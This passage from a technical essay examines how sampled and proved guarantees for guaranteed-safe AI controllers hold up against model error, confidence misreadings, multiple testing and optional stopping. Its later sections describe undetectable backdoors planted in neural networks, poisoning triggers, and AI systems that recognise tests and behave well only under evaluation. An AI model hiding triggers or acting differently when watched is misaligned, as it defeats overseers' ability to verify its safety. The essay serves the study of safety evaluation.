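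In the real grid's records, the engineers find m = 1,000 steps that began in the strained state and count four violations among them. Their best estimate of r is therefore 0.004, which gives p = 0.00089. They can also produce a certificate with values of 0.001 for balanced and 0.005 for strained. The average from strained is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.0045, which is below 0.005, so the check succeeds and proves that p ≤ 0.001 in their model. But the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on r is about 0.0091, and the exact formula then gives p ≤ 0.0020, twice the permitted value, so the data don't support the model that the certificate describes, even though the certificate is valid.

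If the records contained no violations, the engineers would need 665 strained steps to show with 95% confidence that r is at most 0.0045. An episode in this model has 0.22 strained steps on average, so they would need about 2,995 episodes, the same number of violation-free episodes that a direct test of the real grid would need. The exact calculation doesn't reduce the data needed, because every violation in this model goes through the one transition the engineers had to measure.

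A world model can reduce the data needed to estimate the risk of a rare disaster by breaking it into more common events that engineers can measure separately, such as a sensor fault followed by a failure of the backup. This works only if the model is right about how those events combine.

Real data also weaken the argument that a small δ is easy to achieve. Cutting δ from 5% to one in a billion would raise the requirement from 665 clean observations to about 4,600. A simulator could produce the extra runs in seconds, but a grid operator might have to wait years for that many strained steps, and the grid may change in the meantime. The more realistic grid model is also only as reliable as the five years of German data behind its wind chain.

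More observations can't reveal everything that might happen. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 at each step has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 observations. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives guarantees for systems with unknown probabilities, but the user must supply either a list of the possible transitions or a lower limit on the smallest transition probability. Either input is an assumption about the world, and the error probability δ doesn't cover the chance that it is false.

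### Conservative models and sets of models

Under Definition 3.1 in the founding paper, the world model should overestimate the possible effects where feasible. In the toy grid, engineers who are unsure of r could use the highest value they consider possible. If that is 0.0045, the proved bound is 0.001. If it is 0.05, the bound rises to about 0.011, which may be too weak to be useful.

Engineers may be unsure of several numbers at once. Suppose the chance of going from balanced to strained is between 0.15 and 0.25, the chance of returning from strained to balanced is between 0.4 and 0.6, and r is at most 0.0045. Taking the worst value of each gives a bound of about 0.0013, which holds for every model with values in these ranges.

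Proof has an advantage over sampling here. A sampler can simulate the worst model once somebody has identified it, which is easy with three numbers but hard with thousands. A certificate can cover the whole set of models without anyone knowing which one is worst. The third position is therefore too strong if it holds that the two methods are equally exposed to model error.

Sampling can still help explore a set. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) approximates a model's result as a function of its unknown parameters. Simulation can supply the values used to build the approximation, but the simulation's margin of error then adds to the approximation's. The guarantee also depends on a probability distribution over the parameters, so it can leave out a small share of them, which might include the dangerous ones.

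None of these methods covers a possibility that nobody put in the model. If a cyberattack can disconnect all the batteries at once, and no state in the model represents this, wider ranges for the wind won't help. Ord and colleagues argue that conservative values are not enough for risk estimates in general, because the theory, the model or the calculation may be wrong.

### Monitoring the model's predictions

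Dalrymple and colleagues also want to monitor the system while it runs. If observations show that the world model is inaccurate, a trustworthy backup takes over and moves the system to a safe state. For a self-driving car, this might mean pulling over, since switching off the controller would be dangerous.

Monitoring works best on common events. Suppose a balanced grid really becomes strained 40% of the time, not 20%, which raises p from 0.0008 to 0.0018. After 100 balanced steps, the operator would expect about 20 moves to strained but see about 40, far too many to attribute to chance. Those steps take about 80 episodes, and the chance of a violation during them is about 13%.

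An error in r is much harder to catch. If r is 0.036 instead of 0.0036, p is 0.008, but the only visible sign is more violations. One violation wouldn't prove the model wrong, since the model allows for a few, and the harm would already have happened. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by modelling smaller disturbances that precede a violation. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest checking an estimate of a rare disaster against what the same analysis predicts for smaller, more common ones.

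Hatfield-Dodds likes run-time monitoring, but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is true only if the guarantee is about the world, because a guarantee about a model leaves open whether the model is right, and monitoring is one way to find out. But the backup controller needs its own evidence of safety, and an error shared by its model and the main controller's model could make both controllers fail.

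### Shorter deployment periods

A developer can also limit how long each guarantee has to last. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. If the chance of model error is at most one in a million at each step, as they assumed earlier, a grid with five-minute steps has at least a 99.97% chance of running for a day without a model error, compared with about 90% for a year.

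Splitting the year into daily approvals improves the yearly figure only if the model is checked and corrected between them, because 365 daily approvals cover the same 105,120 steps. Those corrections help if the grid is changing slowly, but not if the model has always left out the same rare event, or if one day is long enough for a catastrophe.

Ammann describes a design that needs guarantees over even shorter periods. An advanced controller runs the system while a verifier checks at least two steps ahead. If the advanced controller is about to take the system beyond the point where a simpler, more cautious controller could recover, the simpler one takes over. The verifier relies on a world model to determine which states the simpler controller can recover from, though it doesn't have to predict the advanced controller's long-term behaviour. If the model overstates how much energy the batteries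 can still deliver, the verifier may approve every step until the simpler controller takes over with too little power to prevent a blackout.

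## What a confidence level says about a catastrophe that can happen only once

Suppose the world model is exactly right, and a verifier reports with 99% confidence that a controller's violation probability, p, is below one in a million. The 99% means that the test has at most a 1% chance of approving a controller whose p is one in a million or higher, which is different from a 99% chance that this controller's p is below one in a million.

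People who use confidence levels in their work often misinterpret them. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, showed 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. Respondents endorsed about 3.5 of the six on average, according to the Psychonomic Society's article *Confidence intervals?*. One of the statements was that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. Even specialists such as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain 95% confidence in a software requirement as a more than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets it.

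The two readings can differ a lot. Suppose developers submit a thousand controllers to the test, in which 2,995 clean runs support a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence. Ten are so safe that they nearly always pass, and the other 990 have violation probabilities slightly above 0.001. About 50 of the 990 pass by luck, along with the ten safe ones. The test has stayed within its limit of approving at most 5% of the unsafe controllers, yet about five in six of the bounds it has produced are false.

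### An error rate over many tests

The statistician Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory of confidence intervals in 1937, considered this misreading. He asked whether a quantity has a 99% probability of lying between 1 and 2 once somebody has drawn a sample and calculated that it does. His answer was "obviously in the negative", because the quantity is a constant and either lies between 1 and 2 or doesn't. In the toy grid, p is 0.0008, so if the controller passes, the reported bound of 0.001 is simply true, whereas it would be false if p were 0.0012.

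For Neyman, the 99% describes roughly how often the procedure yields correct statements in the long run, if a statistician always follows it. He compares this to running a game of chance, where the bank knows how often it will win over many games but can't work out how the gamblers have bet by seeing where the roulette ball has stopped.

If probabilities are long-run frequencies, it is unclear what they mean for an event that can't be repeated. This is known as the single-case problem. *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (Neyman, 1977) quotes Richard von Mises, who built a theory of probability on frequencies, as saying that his theory has nothing to do with how likely Germany is to go to war with Liberia again. A global disaster that an AI system could cause only once looks like the same kind of event.

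A confidence level describes how often tests err in the long run, so it makes sense even for a catastrophe that can happen only once. The tests can concern different hypotheses in astronomy, traffic and radiation biology, each with its own error rate, and the overall frequency of errors will still be close to the average of those rates. Neyman complains of often hearing the contrary claim at conferences, that an error rate means something only if one tests the same hypothesis many times. If half of all unsafe AI systems face tests with δ at 5% and the other half face tests with δ at 1%, then in the long run at most about 3% of the unsafe systems will win approval.

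That settles the meaning of δ but not of ε. Within the world model, p is the frequency of violations over many simulated runs, which a computer can repeat indefinitely. To apply p to one real deployment, an operator has to treat this frequency as a degree of belief about a single event, which von Mises's theory does not justify. The operator has to take the same step when the bound on p is proved rather than estimated by sampling.

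A long-run error rate of 5% is also little use to a society that a single error could destroy. If a regulator tests a hundred unsafe systems at 95% confidence, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of approving at least one is about 99.4%.

### The chance of passing the test and then failing

A different calculation gives a guarantee for one system that is deployed once. The feared sequence of events is that the system passes n clean runs and then fails its one real run. If the world model is right and the runs are independent, the probability of this is

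p(1 − p)ⁿ

A very dangerous system will almost certainly fail the test, and a very safe one will almost certainly survive its deployment. The worst case lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = 1/(n + 1), and the probability at that point is

1/(n + 1) × (n/(n + 1))ⁿ

The second factor approaches 1/e as n grows, so the maximum is about 1/(e(n + 1)) and always below 1/(en). For 2,995 runs, the maximum is about 1.2 in 10,000.

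| Violation probability p | Chance of passing 2,995 runs | Chance of passing and then failing the real run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | less than 1 in a trillion | less than 1 in a quadrillion |
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| 0.00033 | 37% | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 74% | 0.7 in 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 97% | 0.1 in 10,000 |

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) derives this limit for a program fault that has survived a number of tests. It extends a result for continuous operation from *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996). If a program starts with N faults and its makers correct each one as soon as it causes a failure, the chance of a failure on the test after the first n is below N/(en). With ten faults and 2,995 tests, the limit is about 1.2 in 1,000. The user has to estimate N, and the proof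 assumes that corrections don't affect the other faults.

The single-deployment bound needs no ε or δ, because one number covers both an unlucky test and an unlucky deployment. About 368,000 clean runs bring the bound down to one in a million, whereas the failure-free test needs about three million to support an ε of one in a million at 95% confidence.

A real controller would have to survive many episodes, though. For a deployment of m runs, the largest possible chance of passing and then failing at least once is

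m/(n + m) × (n/(n + m))^(n/m)

With a test of 2,995 runs, the probability that a system passes without a failure and then fails at least once in deployment can be as high as about 11% if the deployment lasts 1,000 episodes, and 25% if it is as long as the test. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the developer should simulate whole deployments or do far more test runs than the deployment will have episodes.

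The bound also holds only before the test. It limits the chance that a given candidate will pass and then fail its real run, and that chance is small partly because few dangerous candidates pass. But if almost all the candidates are dangerous, most of those that pass will be dangerous too. Suppose developers submit a million controllers, each with a p of 0.003. About 124 of them pass 2,995 runs. The chance that a given controller passes and then fails its real run is less than one in a million, well within the bound. But each of the 124 that passed still has a 0.3% chance of failing, 25 times the figure of 1.2 in 10,000.

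The bound limits the expected number of disasters per candidate, so a regulator can use it to choose a testing policy. But an operator with an approved controller needs to know the chance that it will fail given that it passed, which depends on how safe the candidates were overall.

### Laplace's rule

Bayesian statistics supplies this probability by treating p as uncertain. The user starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it on the test results. The simplest prior is uniform, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After k failures in n runs, the chance that the next run fails is then

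(k + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which reduces to 1/(n + 2) after n runs without a failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls estimates of this kind common in safety work, and applies one to a rare traffic scenario re-enacted 1,000 times on a test track. If none of those runs failed, the estimate would be 1/1,002. After 2,995 runs without a failure, the rule gives about 3.3 in 10,000, nearly three times the single-deployment bound.

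The uniform prior also makes the common misreading almost correct. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* shows that, with this prior, the probability that p is at most ε after n clean runs is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. The usual confidence level is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the two formulas differ by one run. For a bound of 0.001 at 99%, the failure-free formula requires 4,603 clean runs and the Bayesian one 4,602.

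But a uniform prior is a strange assumption to make about a grid controller, because it implies an even chance that the controller fails more than half the time and only a one-in-a-thousand chance that p is below 0.001. Neyman objected in 1937 to choosing a prior on intuitive grounds, because the resulting probabilities need not match any long-run frequency. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that convenient priors add unjustified assumptions, and that the data are too weak to correct them when a test has few or no failures. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives a failure probability of 1.7 in 10,000 after 2,995 clean runs, half of Laplace's figure.

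Bayesian arguments of this sort also give little assurance about long deployments. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that a system that has run for a given number of hours without failure has only a 50:50 chance of running for the same number again without failure. Under the uniform prior, the chance of m more clean runs after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about a half when m equals n.

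### How doubt dominates the risk

Few experts could defend a complete prior. An expert might be willing to say only, "I'm 99% confident that p is at most one in a million." *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out what follows from such a statement alone.

Write x for the claimed bound and y for the doubt, so that the expert believes "p ≤ x" with probability 1 − y. In the worst case, p equals x if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The chance that the next run fails is then

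x(1 − y) + y = x + y − xy

and no opinion consistent with the expert's statement can make it higher. With x at one in a million and y at 0.01, the result is 0.01000099. Doubt supplies almost all of it, so tightening the claim would hardly help.

Bishop and colleagues had seen safety assessments in which someone who is 99% confident that p is below 10⁻⁵ claims only 10⁻³, to be on the safe side. Under the formula, that claim is not cautious enough, because the 1% of doubt alone contributes 10⁻², ten times the claimed figure. To justify treating 10⁻³ as the chance of failure using a bound of 10⁻⁴ on p, an expert needs 99.91% confidence in that bound.

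Assuming that a false claim means certain disaster may be too pessimistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, let the assessor name a fallback bound that holds even if the main claim is false. A fallback of one in a thousand makes the doubt's contribution to the risk a thousand times smaller, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for a flawed analysis. A grid operator might base a fallback on a simple protective device that works whatever the controller does. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, points out that safety analyses often contain material for such fallbacks, which would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

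Over many runs, a controller whose p is uncertain is more likely to survive than one with a known p equal to the first one's average. A controller with a 1% chance of always failing and a 99% chance of never failing has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 runs. A controller known to fail 1% of the time has the same chance of failing its first run, but only about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) proves that, in general, treating the average of p as its true value never overstates the chance of survival. An operator can therefore use x + y − xy as the failure probability per run when calculating survival over many runs, and the result will be conservative.

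### Conservative Bayesian inference

The worst case changes once the system has completed some clean runs, because a system that always failed would have failed already. Conservative Bayesian inference methods take this into account. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 99% confidence that p ≤ x. The method then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst answer after updating on the clean runs.

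Bishop and colleagues proved that for a single belief of this kind, the worst prior puts all its weight on two values of p. One is x, and the other is high enough to be dangerous but low enough to have a fair chance of passing the test. When the doubt is small, this second value is close to 1/(n + 1), which maximises the chance of passing the test and then failing. The table applies their formula to a claimed bound of one in a million.

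| Confidence in the claim before the test | Worst-case chance of failure before the test | Worst-case chance of failure after 2,995 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2.2 in a million |
| 80% | 20% | 29 in a million |
| 1% | 99% | about 880 in a million |

So a few clean runs can add a lot to strong prior confidence. For the expert with 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵, four clean runs are enough to justify the cautious claim of 10⁻³. But the worst case never falls below x, however many clean runs follow, because the expert has not said how far below x the true value might be.

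Bishop and colleagues suggest a way past this limit for software that may be perfect. If the expert gives some prior probability to p being exactly zero, the worst case can keep falling towards zero as clean runs accumulate. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that p is at most 0.0005, including 90% confidence that p is exactly zero. After 1,000 clean runs, the worst case is 0.000032. This doesn't help with the toy grid, because the wind occasionally makes even a faultless controller fail.

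The prior confidence has to come from evidence other than the test. An operator who gets 99% confidence from a set of clean runs and then enters the same runs into the formula has counted them twice. Zhao and colleagues, who apply the method to self-driving cars, suggest basing the prior confidence on how often similar systems that passed similar verification later turned out to be free of safety faults. They also suggest verifying the simple subsystems that bring a car to a safe stop, since the machine-learned parts are much harder to prove correct. If an AI controller has a simpler backup, a certificate for the backup might provide much of the prior confidence in the whole system. There would be little basis for prior confidence in a new kind of AI system with no such backup and no track record.

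Evidence from an earlier setting can raise confidence in a new one, but by less than the same amount of evidence from the new setting would. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that moves to a new area, with 80% prior confidence that it meets a target of 10⁻⁴ and 90% confidence that the new area is no harder than the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, worst-case confidence in a weaker bound of 10⁻³ is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it to about 89.9%, roughly the same increase as 120 more clean scenarios in the new area would give.

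The method can also be applied to a single part of a world model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses it to estimate the probability that a robot moves from an unsafe state to a catastrophic one when the only data come from runs without a catastrophe. Engineers could estimate the probability that a grid moves from the strained state to the violated state in the same way.

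Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the most conservative prior for one question is generally not the most conservative for another. An assessor who wants to know the chance of surviving the next thousand runs has to search for the worst prior again. The answer also depends on the statistical model. They cite earlier work in which small departures from independence between runs had a significant effect. Independent runs are easy to arrange in a simulator, but independence is much less certain on a real grid, where one storm can affect many episodes.

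### Choosing the error allowance

In Neyman's theory, the acceptable error rate depends on which error matters more, and to whom. For example, the manufacturer of a chemical that may cause cancer may be more anxious to avoid a false verdict that it is dangerous, while the people who will use it are more anxious to avoid a false verdict that it is safe. Developers and the public may disagree about AI systems in the same way. In the failure-free test, δ limits the chance of approving an unsafe system, which is the error the public would be more anxious to avoid.

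As a rough calculation, suppose a simulated run costs a thousandth of a cent, so a million runs cost $10, and the verifier is testing for an ε of one in a million. If the controller is unsafe and has a probability δ of passing, the expected cost is the price of the runs plus δ times the loss from a false approval. This is lowest when δ equals the cost of 1/ε runs, here $10, divided by the loss. For a loss of $1 billion, the best δ is one in 100 million. A δ of 5% would be best only if approving an unsafe controller cost about $200.

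The 95% level is therefore a convention with no special justification for catastrophes, even though reactor licensing also uses it. Ladkin and Littlewood give tables for 95% and 99% but say in a footnote that they do not endorse these levels generally.

A sensible rule is that δ should be no larger than ε. Someone who has only the two numbers, and treats δ as the probability that the bound is wrong, must allow for a chance of failure of almost ε + δ. At 95% confidence, a bound of one in a million therefore supports only a claim that the chance of failure is at most about 5%. Lowering δ to one in a million reduces that total to two in a million, but requires 13.8 million clean runs instead of three million. Making δ smaller than ε can reduce the number of runs needed to keep the total below a fixed limit. For a total of one in a million, splitting it equally between ε and δ takes 29 million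 runs, while setting δ to about a seventeenth of ε takes 17.7 million.

The sum can greatly overstate the danger when the assessor knows how many clean runs the system completed. A controller that passes 2,995 runs by luck is probably only a little worse than the bound, since a much worse one would have failed. Conservative Bayesian inference accounts for this, but it requires some prior confidence that the assessor can defend.

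Taking δ as the doubt also assumes that enough of the candidates are good. If at least half of them meet the bound and nearly always pass, the share of false bounds among those that pass is at most about δ. If only one in a hundred does, the share can be up to about 99 times δ. Keeping the doubt at one in a million would then require a δ of about one in 100 million, which takes 18.4 million clean runs instead of 13.8 million.

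## Whether sampling still works when the system was found by search or has hidden triggers

The failure-free formula bounds the chance that one unsafe controller, fixed before the test, completes n simulated runs without a violation. But AI developers usually train and test many versions and keep the best, and training itself searches an enormous number of possible networks. Someone may also have built the system to pass tests, or may choose the conditions it faces after release.

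### Testing many candidates and keeping the winners

Suppose a developer wants 99% confidence that a controller's violation probability is at most one in a million, which requires 4.6 million runs without a violation. If the developer tests a million controllers whose violation probabilities are all slightly above one in a million, each has almost a 1% chance of passing, so nearly 10,000 of them pass. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013) point out in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that an error becomes practically certain as the number of tests grows.

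The remedy is to divide the error allowance among the candidates. If each of N candidates gets fresh runs and an allowance of δ/N, the chance that any unsafe one passes is at most N × δ/N, which is δ. The number of clean runs that each candidate needs becomes

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million candidates, ln N is 13.8, so each candidate needs 18.4 million runs instead of 4.6 million. Among the million bad controllers, the expected number that pass falls from almost 10,000 to 0.01. As with a single test, a passing controller's chance of being safe still depends on how many of the candidates were good.

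Testing all million candidates this way takes 18.4 trillion runs, or about seven months on a thousand processors at a millisecond a run. The developer can use far fewer runs by picking a winner with a modest number of them and then testing only the winner on fresh ones. The final test needs 4.6 million runs, because the developer chose the winner before drawing them. But if the winner fails and the developer then tests the runner-up, δ has to be split between the two final tests.

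D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, save runs in a similar way. Their candidates are strategies for making the choices in a Markov decision process, a model in which some steps are random and others are choices. After each round they discard the worse half of the strategies and give the freed runs to the rest. On a model of a wireless network, this took 1.2 million runs per result, compared with about 270 million for an earlier method that gave each of 4,000 strategies 67,937 runs. Testing a single strategy to the same precision would have taken 26,492 runs, so correcting for 4,000 strategies made each test only about 2.6 times as long.

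Developers often don't know in advance how many candidates they will try. They can instead give the candidates shares of δ that never add up to more than the whole, such as 6/(π²i²) for the i-th candidate. The millionth candidate then needs 32.7 million clean runs. Making each share half the previous one also keeps the total below δ, but the millionth candidate would then need 693 billion clean runs.

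### Tuning on the test runs and stopping at a good moment

All the candidates can share one set of runs if the developer lists them before drawing it, because the chances of error can be added up even when the errors aren't independent. The formula no longer holds if the developer tunes a controller on the runs meant to test it, because a network trained until it handles 2,995 particular winds may fail in most others.

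To cover that case, N has to include every network the training could have produced. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 million. A bound of 0.001 would then require about 11 billion clean runs, compared with 2,995 if the runs are drawn fresh after training.

A developer can also invalidate the formula's result without changing the controller. Suppose the controller's violation probability is 0.0012 and the limit is 0.001. The developer restarts the count after every violation and stops at the first streak of 2,995 clean runs. Any particular set of 2,995 runs has only a 2.7% chance of being clean, but such a streak occurs after about 29,500 runs on average. At a millisecond a run, that takes half a minute.

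Confidence intervals have the same weakness, as *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves for the standard ones, including Clopper–Pearson. For some values of p, recomputing the interval after every run is certain to eventually produce one that excludes the true value, however high the confidence level. Budde and colleagues describe a repair that lowers δ at every check by just enough to compensate, but the reduction is very hard to calculate even for a few hundred runs.

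A confidence sequence avoids the problem. It gives an interval after every run, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain p. The user can therefore stop at any time, for any reason.

One way to build a confidence sequence resembles betting. To test whether p could equal some value q, the user starts with a stake of 1. Before each run, the user predicts the probability of a violation from the results so far. After the run, the user multiplies the stake by the predicted probability of the observed result, divided by the probability of that result if p equals q. If p does equal q, the stake stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The user rules out every q whose stake has reached 1/δ, and the remaining values form the interval.

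The number of runs needed depends on how good the predictions are. If the user predicts with Laplace's rule, ruling out violation rates of 0.001 or more at 95% confidence takes about 12,400 clean runs, about four times as many as the failure-free test. That test is also a bet of this kind, but the user always predicts a clean run with certainty and loses the whole stake at the first violation. If the user puts half the stake on each way of predicting, it takes about 3,700 clean runs, and the user can continue after a violation.

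Kueffner and colleagues developed their method for systems whose transition probabilities are unknown and whose runs are expensive, as they would be on a real grid. Researchers usually build the model from data, with a confidence interval for each transition, and collect more data if the result is too imprecise. Kueffner and colleagues list six earlier works that reused the full δ in every round of data collection, which invalidates those works' proofs. Ashok and colleagues divided δ among the rounds, but their code had a bug in that step.

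On a set of standard models, a corrected version of Ashok and colleagues' method needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while the best new method needed 1.3 times as many. These tests assumed that the user knows which transitions are possible and lacks only their probabilities.

### Triggers too rare to sample

Suppose a controller works normally unless a 64-bit field in its input has one particular value, in which case it causes a blackout. If the test inputs are random, a tester needs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ runs for a 99% chance of hitting that value. At a billion runs a second, this would take about 2,700 years.

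A sampled bound of one in a million would still be true of this controller, since random inputs set off the trigger only about once in 18 billion billion runs. But inputs may not be random after release, because whoever planted the trigger can send it. A proved bound that averages over random inputs would be true but useless for the same reason.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding the trigger by examining the network can be infeasible. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a network for loan decisions. The network is accurate on the bank's test data, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

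Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any model so that nobody without the key can detect it by trying inputs. The trigger is a valid digital signature, which the network can check but only the holder of the key can produce. Even someone who reads the network's code can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and clean versions differ, though they might notice the part that checks signatures.

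For two narrower types of network, both with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. To plant the backdoor, the trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

### What undetectable backdoors mean for proofs

A signature-based backdoor defeats sampling but not necessarily proof, because a prover can inspect the code and reject any network that might contain a signature checker. The result for single-hidden-layer networks limits proof as well. Suppose honest training always produced networks of this type in which no small change to the input could flip a decision, and an efficient prover could certify this for most of them. The prover could never certify a backdoored network, because a small change to the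 input can flip its decision. It would therefore tell honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

So an efficient and sound prover must also fail to certify practically all honest networks. A regulator who requires a proof would therefore reject nearly all honest networks along with the backdoored ones, while accepting sampled bounds on ordinary inputs would let both in. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying robustness.

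*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) goes further for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. If the compression is strong enough, honest and backdoored weights have almost the same probability distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart.

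Their backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a different one that produces nearly the same output. A grid controller with this flaw might respond to a strained grid as if it were balanced. Honestly trained networks of this class also contain such pairs of inputs, so no prover can certify that a network of this class has none. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently find the pairs in an honestly trained network.

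One way around the problem is to verify the training instead of the finished network. The trainer would prove that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, using random numbers from the client or a public random beacon. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this works only when the client is buying computing power alone. A firm that also supplies the expertise is much harder to check.

Another option is to disable backdoors without finding them. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the network's answers can cancel out small changes, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use larger ones. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that some backdoors can be weakened or removed without being found if the correct answers, rather than the network, have suitable properties. However, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*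 (2024) shows that defence with limited computing power is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation (hiding how a program works).

Many attackers with less control over training can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that any training procedure that installs a trigger through labels alone can also be used to learn it. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and reconstruct the trigger. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. But a tester who has never seen the trigger has no such examples, so the result is more useful after an incident than before release.

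### Systems that recognise a test

A cue that is absent from tests but present throughout deployment would be worse than a 64-bit trigger, which is also absent from nearly all ordinary use. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that advanced AI models can often recognise when they are being tested. This undermines the assumption that test runs resemble deployment, because a system that can tell the difference can behave well in tests and badly in deployment.

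A grid controller might detect that it is in a simulator because, for example, the wind takes only 41 values or every episode starts at midnight. Millions of clean runs would be evidence about its behaviour in the simulator but not on the grid. More runs wouldn't help, because they would all contain the same cue. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as one reason tests can't easily rule out a system that is trying to subvert its evaluation.

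In guaranteed-safe AI, this counts as an error in the world model, which leaves out something the controller can detect. A proof improves on sampling here only if it covers inputs that the simulator never produces. If it covers just the model's 41 wind values, it doesn't cover real readings that fall between them either. Developers can make a test harder to recognise by replaying recorded sensor data, but a controller could still detect that the recorded grid doesn't react to its actions.

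### Opponents whose choices have no probabilities

An attacker's inputs, like a neighbouring country's decision to cut its electricity exports, have no known probabilities. Computer scientists call such choices nondeterministic. D'Argenio and colleagues give the example of a virus spreading through a computer network. A Markov chain gives the probability that the virus reaches a certain machine if it moves at random. But if the virus can choose where to go next, it might reach that machine almost every time, and the Markov chain would not show this.

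A strategy is a rule that determines every choice. Each strategy turns the model back into an ordinary Markov chain with its own violation probability, and a guarantee against an opponent has to cover the highest of these probabilities. Suppose that in the toy grid the neighbour can cut its exports whenever the grid is strained. Cutting them raises the chance of a violation at that step from 0.0036 to 0.036 and lowers the chance of settling by the same amount.

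| What the neighbour does when the grid is strained | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Never cuts exports | 0.0008 |
| Cuts them with a probability somewhere between 10% and 30% | at most 0.0030 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0.0044 |
| Anything it likes | at most 0.008 |

The range from 10% to 30% defines a set of distributions, which is useful when engineers know something about an opponent but not enough to give a single probability.

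A simulator has to decide what the neighbour does before it can compute the next step, so a batch of runs covers only one strategy for the neighbour. For this reason, Legay and Delahaye's survey includes a "big warning" that statistical model checking can't verify models that mix random and nondeterministic behaviour. In the toy grid, deciding what the neighbour does by coin toss gives about half the worst-case probability. The gap can be much larger. If a disaster requires thirty particular choices in a row, each between two options, a coin-tossing simulator produces it about once in a billion runs, while an opponent who knows the sequence can cause it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation.

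Worst-case methods don't need to pick a strategy. A certificate checker repeats its usual comparison of averages for every option in every state. For the grid with an unpredictable neighbour, we can assign 0.008 to balanced and 0.04 to strained. From balanced, the average is 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008. From strained, it is 0.5 × 0.008 + 0.0036 = 0.0076 if the neighbour keeps exporting and 0.004 + 0.036 = 0.04 if it doesn't. No average exceeds the value assigned to its state, so p is at most 0.008 whatever the neighbour does. A model with thirty such two-way choices has over a billion strategies, even counting only those in which the opponent always makes the same choice in the same state, but the checker needs only sixty checks to cover those choices.

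Researchers can also sample the strategies themselves. D'Argenio and colleagues represent each strategy by a single number and calculate its choice in each situation from that number, rather than storing a list of choices. In *Digging for Decision Trees*, Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024) used this technique to schedule trucks in an open-pit mine, because exact methods couldn't handle even small versions of the problem. They note that the technique works when good strategies are fairly common, but usually fails when success requires many decisions that each have only one right answer. A carefully planned attack is likely to require many such decisions.

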